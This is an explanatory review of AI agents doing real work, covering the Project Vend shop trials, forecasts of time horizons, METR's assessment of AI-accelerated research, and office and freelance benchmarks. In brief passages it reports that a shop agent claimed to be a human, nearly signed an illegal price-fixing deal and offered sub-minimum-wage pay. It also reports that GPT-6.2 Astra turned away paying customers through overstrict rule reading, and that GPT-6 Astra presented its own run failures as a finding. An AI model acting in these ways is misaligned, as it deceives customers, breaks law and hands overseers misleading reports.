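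In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Because the customers were real, there was no reason to suspect that the business was a simulation. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

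Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business now rarely lost money in a week, and it expanded to New York and London. The new models may not be the only reason, because Anthropic changed much else at the same time. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before it answered a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The customers had also grown tired of haggling.

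Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline, but this probably didn't help. The new agent approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

Sonnet 4.5 was still easy to mislead. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When another report came in, this time of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the employee who sent it as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. People had to deliver the goods, stack the shelves and sort out disputes. Project Vend shows that a model with better tools and procedures can run a friendly office shop at a profit most weeks. Anthropic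 never ran the old model with the new setup, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is much harsher. Three models each thought up and launched five real online businesses, with $1,000 for each. The models had bank accounts, a browser and email but were not supposed to get human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rules and reports that all 15 businesses, which opened on 30 November 2026, had lost money after 77 hours.

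| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten every model in the table. Fable, which had been timid in the simulated vending business, was the only model that sold steadily, taking $698 for products such as funeral programs and energy-code reports for builders. It spent more than that on advertising, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

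Three days is a very short time for a new business to make a profit, and the losses don't include the cost of running the models. But the sales figures don't depend on what the agents reported about themselves. They also show again how misleading comparisons across dates can be. In the Village's merchandise contest in summer 2025, Claude Opus 4 made a $126 profit with an audience that already knew the agents. Fable 5.2, which is several generations newer, lost money selling to strangers. Andon Labs has tested only one generation of models under the new rules, so there is no trend in real profits yet.

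## How past forecasts fared and how far the trend can be extended

Several people have forecast OSWorld scores or software time horizons, and the results are now in or nearly in. Most forecasts were fairly close, and the misses were in both directions, but none extended much more than a year ahead.

### Forecasts and results

AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every kind of work by 2030. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that a forecasting group published in April 2025, included a forecast of the OSWorld score for that summer. A few months later, when the best score was 45%, commenters on an online forum estimated what it would be in December.

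In late 2025, a METR employee asked about a dozen colleagues to predict the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026. Cotra published a forecast for the same date in January 2026 and revised it in March. The table also includes SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median, about end of 2024 | OSWorld: 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% | Low |
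| Survey median, about end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified: 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | High |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OSWorld: 65% in August 2025 | About a month late | Slightly high |
| Forum commenters, mid-2025 | OSWorld: about 80% by end of 2025 | 72.6% | High |
| METR staff, late 2025 | Horizon at end of 2026: 68% chance above 16 hours, 29% above 32 | 27 hours in November | Right side of both |
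| Cotra, January 2026 | Horizon at end of 2026: 24 hours | 27 hours in November | Slightly low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Horizon at end of 2026: over 100 hours | 27 hours in November | High so far |

The survey median was too low by about four months of progress at OSWorld's average rate of 0.14 log-odds a month, and the forum's 80% was too high by about three months. Epoch AI first recorded the year-end score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Against the first figure, the survey would have been two months too low and the forum five months too high. The forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* was 71.9%, within a point of the corrected score, but it is the latest estimate from only 12 people, who may have updated it as new scores appeared.

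The forum forecast came close despite a doubtful method. One commenter started from a sample in which 45% of tasks took up to about 27 actions, assumed that the number of actions would double every three months, and predicted 100 actions and a score of 80% by December. But few OSWorld tasks are 100 actions long, and Epoch AI doesn't expect length to explain much of the difference between models. Another commenter expected that by December the horizon would reach eight minutes and the score would exceed 80%. At METR's usual slope, an eight-minute horizon implies a score of 77% on two-minute tasks, which would have been a better forecast.

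*Checking in on AI-2027*, an online review, estimates that the AI-2027 scenario is running weeks, not months, behind schedule. The best single model in September 2025 scored 62.9% on OSWorld, just short of the scenario's forecast, and the review reports a higher score for a framework built around GPT-5. The comparison is loose because the forecast was for the original OSWorld, while the results come from the repaired version.

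The survey respondents underestimated progress in computer use and overestimated progress in software repair. *AI 2027* overestimated software repair by more than they did. It forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project. The tests probably explain these opposite errors better than any difference between the two kinds of work. SWE-bench scores had already reached 72% around the time of the survey, and all the models that Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems. To reach the forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined. OSWorld scores started at 24.5%, so they had much further to rise.

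Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours. Extending METR's long-run trend gave a little under 20, and Cotra raised the figure in case growth had sped up. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra decided the forecast was far too low.

So far the January forecast has done better than the revision. The revision could still be right about METR's older kind of task, because Kinniment and colleagues measured the 27 hours on harder tasks. But the revision relied heavily on a single uncertain estimate. The increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 1.2 doublings in nine months, much slower than METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months. Either the 12 hours was too high or the two sets of tasks aren't comparable.

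The METR staff's two probability estimates also look good, but they concern the same number, so they count as one success. The staff also gave a roughly 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report, which was sensible given how much the task set has changed.

The same forecaster can overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for AI reaching eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt, 2025). For 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15% to 30%, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR later estimated a much larger speedup for Anthropic.

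The survey's respondents forecast benchmark scores fairly well but were less accurate about effects outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, nearly twice as much.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best argument for faster progress is that AI models now help build their successors, so each generation could shorten the wait for the next. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether this speedup has begun at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

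Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

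METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index covers only well-specified tasks. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

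Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace would take a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. A model's ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

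research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

With compute unchanged, producing two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises the labor estimate to about ten times, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. If better models keep increasing that gain, the pace could double again soon, and a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. By the same reasoning, though, the easy improvements run out faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

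The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless somebody deliberately slows development. That forecast depends more on METR's assessment than on any other evidence, so it shares the assessment's uncertainty.

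Lifland and colleagues also calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but public time horizons are well behind that scenario. At the scenario's pace, a typical trajectory would reach software horizons of about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to only about five hours at 80%.

The best counter-argument is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's running thread that began in 2024. Progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic's speed-up may therefore be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, arriving later, which would give no reason to expect another doubling of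 the pace. The evidence that might decide between this explanation and METR's is among the redacted material.

The published data also fit more than one trend. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also matches the few points quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

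Even if AI has caused most of the speed-up, a shortage of compute for experiments could stop it from compounding. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that doubling the pace mostly through extra labor rules out the strictest version of this objection, that more labor achieves almost nothing without more compute. The shortage could still appear later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

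### Limits on compute, money and releases

The best argument for a slowdown is that developers can't keep raising the share of training compute they devote to reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that works especially well on tasks with checkable answers. A developer that devotes 5% can raise that tenfold, to half the total, without buying more chips, but only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. Time horizons grew at about that rate before 2024, doubling roughly every seven months, so they could return to that pace once the one-off increase is over.

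An early-2026 version of this argument put the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of slowing through November 2026. The argument may still be right about 2027, but Anthropic's speed-up is evidence against it if AI caused that speed-up.

Total compute may also grow more slowly. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which delayed its projected takeoff to superintelligence by roughly six months to a year. But revenue has grown fast enough to pay for many more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only part of the year, and no industry can sustain that rate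 for long.

Developers can also withhold models, as Anthropic at first did with Claude Mythos Preview. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause. A pause in releases would delay office automation even if the unreleased models kept improving. If developers also stopped training stronger models, the trend would flatten.

### Errors built into the trend line

Computer-use trends are based on so few data points that a single unusual release can change the slope. Opus 4.6 did this to Cotra's forecast, even though METR had far more data on software than there is on computer use.

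The choice of tests also favors tasks on which models are improving quickly. A benchmark attracts attention when current models fail most of it and the next ones seem likely to do better. Researchers drop tests that every model passes and seldom report ones that no model can start, so a trend drawn from popular benchmarks tends to overstate progress on work in general. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three measures consisting largely of programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. A fourth measure, in which models had no external tools, showed no similar acceleration, though it had too little early data to be conclusive.

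Once a test becomes popular, developers train for it. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise SWE-bench scores. Such training can make the trend in scores smoother and steeper without an equal gain on the work that the test represents. Forecasters who allow for this can still be wrong, as were those who expected heavy optimization to push SWE-bench scores close to 90%.

Part of the gain in some record scores also came from a better harness. Extending a trend line through these scores assumes that developers will keep finding harness improvements of the same size.

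Public scores also lag behind the models developers have internally. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but including the internal models makes that reading hard to defend. Recent internal releases raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forecast based on public scores may therefore underestimate what developers have internally and still be right about what an employer can buy.

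Finally, successive doublings may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, its horizon has just passed through the easy range, and extrapolating from its past growth would overestimate how quickly the next few doublings will come.

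### From 74 minutes to a working month

The projection below starts from Claude Opus 5's 74-minute computer-use horizon, the more favorable of the two estimates. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the number of doublings needed is

log<sub>2</sub>(10,020 / 74) = 7.1

The horizon would take roughly 25 months to reach one working month if it doubles every 3.6 months, and roughly 50 if it doubles every seven. Counting from September 2026, when Opus 5 was on the leaderboard, that would be October 2028 or late 2030. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

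| Assumption | Doublings | Months at 3.6 each | Months at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 minutes to 167 hours, 50% success | 7.1 | 25 | 50 |
| Start from 39 minutes | 8.0 | 29 | 56 |
| Require 80% success | 9.4 | 34 | 66 |
| Require 99% success | 14.7 | 53 | 103 |
| Stop at a 40-hour week | 5.0 | 18 | 35 |

Among the disputed assumptions, the doubling time changes the date most, by about two years. Requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings, or 8 to 16 months, and the choice between Opus 5's two leaderboard entries adds at most about half a year. Only requiring near-perfect work has a larger effect than the doubling time. Reaching 99% success takes 53 months even at the fast pace, and that estimate extends METR's formula far beyond anything researchers have measured.

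The doubling time may also change. Starting at 3.6 months, the first row would take 19 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, or 35 months if each took 10% more. Some of the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is already in the 2026 trend for public models, so halving the doubling time to account for it would risk counting the same progress twice.

Results in 2027 should help show whether progress is following the fast pace or the slow one. By the end of that year, the computer-use horizon would be about 27 hours at the fast pace and about six hours at the slow pace. If every task in *OSWorld 2.0* is treated as having the median length, those horizons correspond to binary completion rates of about 92% and 76%. But faulty scoring checks could keep even an excellent agent below 92%, so a lower score would not prove that progress is following the slow pace.

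Confirming a 167-hour horizon would be much harder, and agents could reach it before anyone has a good way to measure it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Doing the same with 50 tasks of 167 hours each would take 16,700 hours and cost more than $5 million at the same hourly rate.

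These dates don't predict when jobs will be automated. An agent with a 167-hour horizon at 50% success would fail half of its month-long tasks, and an experienced employee might finish the same tasks in much less than a month. The test tasks also come with a clear goal, which office workers often have to work out for themselves.

Automation could also come sooner than the projection suggests, because few office jobs consist of month-long tasks. An agent with a short horizon but very high reliability could take over most of a job made up of short, separate tasks. People may also be able to split longer projects into shorter tasks. Cotra suggests that agents able to complete 80-hour tasks consistently might handle much larger software projects if some planned the work and others carried it out. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself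 take two months.

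## Tests on professional work judged by experts

A script can check whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, but not whether a client would accept the report built around that total. Several newer tests therefore take their tasks from paid work, and some have experts judge the results. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, a fixed rule decides whether an agent has passed an OSWorld task, while experts assess the results in OpenAI's GDPval. Experts can reject work for faults that nobody thought to write a check for, such as a chart too cluttered to read. But they are slow and expensive, which limits how many models anyone can test this way.

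### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI uses its own staff's work as a test. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over parts of the job to AI agents, which failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger trial in October. They graded six models against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

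The October round had 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, group them into graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into one chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

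*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reports results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. OpenAI had promised "professional outputs that match industry standards" on its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have agents approve their own drafts.

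If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's Fable line gained 17 points in one generation and OpenAI's Astra line gained nothing. With so few tasks, luck could account for part of that.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch AI keeps in the test. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removes tasks once agents master them, the test will contain only tasks that agents fail, no matter how much of the job agents have taken over.

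Few of the reported faults have much to do with using a screen. For example, an agent can misread a failed experiment whether it ran the experiment by clicking or by writing code. GPT-6 Astra was also good at operating an interface for long stretches. Mantell and Stewart report that it won 98% of its runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty, in a test that requires clicking the right things on the screen.

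### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork had already completed. They include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio editing, data analysis and web apps. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a median price of $200 per project. The sample covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves direct contact with the client, such as tutoring.

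Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, in which the best agent, Manus, had an acceptance rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models in July 2026. The table gives acceptance rates for two developers' models, with project counts calculated from the percentages.

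| Model | Accepted | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The set-up improved along with the models. In 2025 the agents worked through either typed commands or the screen, with a budget of $30 per project, and the leaderboard used the better result. For the last GPT model and the last two Claude models in the table, the Center for AI Safety used the developers' own coding agents and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. These agents had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent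 revised it. Some of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is therefore probably due to the new set-up. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 shared that set-up apart from the budget, and the gap of 18 projects between them is unlikely to be chance.

Most of the work is still well short of professional quality. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures.

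The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four earlier agents, for which people had accepted 3.3% of projects overall. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help compare them. But its acceptance rates overstated the improvement: they were five to six times the earlier 3.3%, while the rate from human evaluators had doubled.

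### GDPval, and why it looked so different

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, viewed models from the same period far more favorably. Their test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts compare a model's result with a professional's, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

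Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in GDPval's first round, won or tied just under half of its comparisons with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the leading models were approaching experts in quality and improving roughly linearly. OpenAI later reported win-or-tie rates of 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. However, evaluators accepted GPT-5.2's work on only six of 240 freelance projects.

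Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the agents had to produce. A large part of the freelance work is visual or in specialized formats, such as animation and computer-aided design. The agents' few early successes on freelance projects were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. GDPval has more of the written and numerical work that language models do well. A freelance project can also require several files that must be consistent with one another, and a single missing file can make the whole project fail. Scale Labs found incomplete work in 35.7% of failed projects and poor quality in 45.6%.

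Project length is a less likely explanation, because the Center for AI Safety found that acceptance did not fall as human working time rose. Agents still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's formula for time horizons therefore fits these projects badly. It would give Fable 5 a horizon of about 100 minutes, based on its 15.8% acceptance rate and the median project length, but a 30-minute project could easily be harder for the model than a 30-hour one.

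GDPval's tasks are closer to ordinary office work than the other test's projects, which include rings and cartoons, so the 2.5% result on that test probably understates how well AI can do office work. But GDPval also makes the work easier by supplying context. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they received more context, and in many jobs finding it is part of the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and expect models that score higher on them to be more useful in practice. They add that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession.

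Winning a comparison is also different from meeting a standard. On GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval that doesn't rely on its expert judges, *AI Benchmark Report* (2026) lists ratings of 1,932 for Fable 5 and 1,890 for Opus 4.8. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, Fable 5 would win only about 56% of its comparisons with Opus 4.8. Yet evaluators accepted nearly twice as many freelance projects from Fable 5 as from Opus 4.8.

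GDPval gives little evidence about how well agents operate software through a screen, because the experts see only the finished work, and an agent can produce a good report or spreadsheet entirely through code.

### Office tasks with a time and a price

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, tested agents on documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Office workers proposed 1,715 tasks of the kind they would give an assistant or intern, and the researchers kept 100. Twenty people then did the tasks without AI, which took 2.3 hours on average. The prices for about a fifth of the tasks are based on similar outsourced work, and experts estimated the other prices.

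Experts also helped write the grading criteria, but code applies them. A file scores zero if it fails any basic usability check, such as whether it opens and can be edited. Otherwise it earns points for completed requirements, about 20 per task, and loses points for damage the user would have to repair.

| Worker | Score out of 100 | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.8 | $6.86 | 2.3 hours |
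| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | $1.48 | 31 minutes |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | $0.22 | 12 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | $0.77 | 23 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | $0.61 | 11 minutes |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | $1.76 | 2.3 hours |

The human score is surprisingly low, especially as it uses the best of at least two people's attempts at each task, and 29% of those attempts scored zero. Either the junior workers did poor work or the checks are stricter than most managers would be. In both cases, comparing the models with the human score is more informative than comparing them with 100. GLM-5.2 reached about 64% of the human score. All five models come from Chinese developers, and Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the five, had done far worse than Claude Opus 4.8 on *OSWorld 2.0*, so the leading American models might well do better here too.

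A mediocre draft can still be worth having at these prices. The average task pays just under $3 an hour, so GLM-5.2's draft covers its cost if it saves the worker half an hour, after subtracting the time spent checking and fixing it. Qwen's draft has to save only about four and a half minutes. The required savings would be smaller at higher wages.

Longer tasks got lower scores, and the drop was steeper for the models than for people. The results probably differ from those on the freelance projects because these tasks all involve office documents, where more hours usually mean more details to get right. The freelance projects included work as different as logos and web apps, so differences other than length could also affect the scores.

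Zhou and colleagues also ran Kimi K2.6 in the same harness with three different sets of permitted actions. This comparison is the most direct evidence here on whether screen use is the bottleneck.

| Permitted actions | OmegaUse-OfficeVal | OSWorld's office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 14.4 | 55.6 |
| Screen only | 0.8 | 68.9 |
| Both | 13.8 | 77.6 |

On OSWorld's short tasks, giving the model access to the screen as well as code raised its score by 22 points. On the long tasks, adding the screen made no difference, and the model achieved almost nothing with the screen alone. Poor screen use was the main limit on an agent that had no alternative. But employers can let agents use code, and those agents still fall well short of people for other reasons, which better screen use would not do much to fix.

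Kimi K2.6 is an older model, and the best newer models lost very few points when they worked from screenshots alone on Artificial Analysis's office tasks, though those tasks were probably easier. Visual work may also differ from office tasks. The Center for AI Safety considers operating professional applications one of the agents' weakest skills, and GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture is consistent with an agent failing to get a good result from the 3D program. The Center's new set-up added the screen tool, the larger budget and the critic together, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much the screen tool contributed.

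### A broader exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is the broadest of these tests, with more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work, developed with over 250 industry experts. Like OSWorld, it uses fixed rules rather than expert judgment to determine whether an agent has passed. In June 2026, agents built from common models and harnesses fully passed, on average, fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier.

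That figure is low, but it covers the hardest tasks and averages in weaker models, so it isn't comparable with Fable 5's 15.8% on freelance projects. It also combines results from different harnesses and doesn't show whether agents struggled to operate the computer or to do the work itself. Tracking progress will also require care because the organizers keep adding tasks, so a flat score could mean that agents improved while the test got harder.

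Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* to how this exam and GDPval choose their fields, by share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and finance. That selection is sensible for comparing the newest models, but broad coverage is an advantage when judging how much office work agents could take over. The ranking of models also depends heavily on which work is tested. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks.

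### Acceptance rates and steady trends

Acceptance rates have risen, but with less sign of a steady pace than on OSWorld. The best result on the freelance projects went from 6 accepted in October 2025 to 10 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 38 with Fable 5, released in June. In log-odds, the gain was about 0.13 a month in the first period and 0.37 in the second, compared with an average of 0.14 on OSWorld. The first gain is only four projects, about the size of its sampling error, and the second includes the effect of the new harness. The apparent acceleration may therefore not be real, although the overall rise is too large to be chance.

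Scale Labs had seen steady progress before the acceptance rate rose much. When evaluators compared two agents' work directly, they consistently ranked newer models above older ones, even while nearly all of the models' projects were unacceptable.

Steady improvement in an agent can produce a sudden rise in acceptance. This can happen, for example, when a client accepts a project only if all 20 of its requirements are met, and the agent's chance of meeting each one is independent of the rest.

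| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

Quality rises by five points from each row to the next, while acceptance roughly triples. Someone tracking only acceptance would see almost no progress at first and then a great deal. Years of low acceptance rates would therefore be poor evidence that agents had stopped improving, and it would be hard to predict from a smooth benchmark trend when clients will start accepting their work.

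In this example, the next five points would take acceptance from 36% to 100%. Acceptance is unlikely to rise that quickly in real projects, because their requirements are not equally hard. Epoch AI's models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run, and requirements like that may be the last to be met.

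## The argument from reliable computer use to partial and then full automation

A benchmark score shows what an agent can do, but drawing conclusions about office jobs from it requires a further argument. Tekofsky's argument, spelled out, has five steps.

1. Many office jobs consist entirely of actions on a computer.
2. An agent that can operate any program through the screen can work in those jobs without a custom connection to each employer's software.
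3. Agents are getting more reliable at operating programs and better at deciding what to do.
4. Agents will therefore take over some of the tasks in these jobs.
5. If they keep improving, they will eventually take over all of them.

Tekofsky applies this to "much of" computer-based work, not all of it, and suggests that agents that can master computer use might do a wide range of remote work.

Such an agent is also called a "drop-in remote worker", a term popularized by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It would join a company like a new remote employee, go through onboarding, message colleagues in the team chat and use the same software as everyone else. Aschenbrenner thought it might shorten the period of partial automation, because integrating weaker AI into a firm's systems takes a lot of work, and firms could still be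 doing that work when an agent that doesn't require it arrives.

OSWorld and similar tests provide evidence mainly about whether agents are getting more reliable. They provide almost no evidence that office jobs consist only of computer actions, because their designers choose tasks that consist only of such actions. Whether better agents would take over some of the tasks in a job, and later all of them, depends on how those tasks fit together and on the cost of running an agent and checking its work.

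### Code instead of the screen

The argument assumes that agents will operate every program through the screen, but using code is often cheaper and more accurate. Tekofsky acknowledges that other ways of working might largely bypass agents' trouble with screens.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an agent can get mainly through code on *OSWorld 2.0*. The main agent reads and edits files and application data directly, and calls a second, screenshot-based agent only when it finds no other route. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 26.9% of the tasks this way, compared with 20.6% when it worked from screenshots in the benchmark's own harness. The main agent called the screenshot agent in 28 of the 108 tasks and in 1.1% of its steps.

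Code has an advantage over screenshots because a short script can read exactly what a file contains. In a screenshot, a spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 looks the same whether it holds a formula or a typed number, and rows that affect the total may be hidden.

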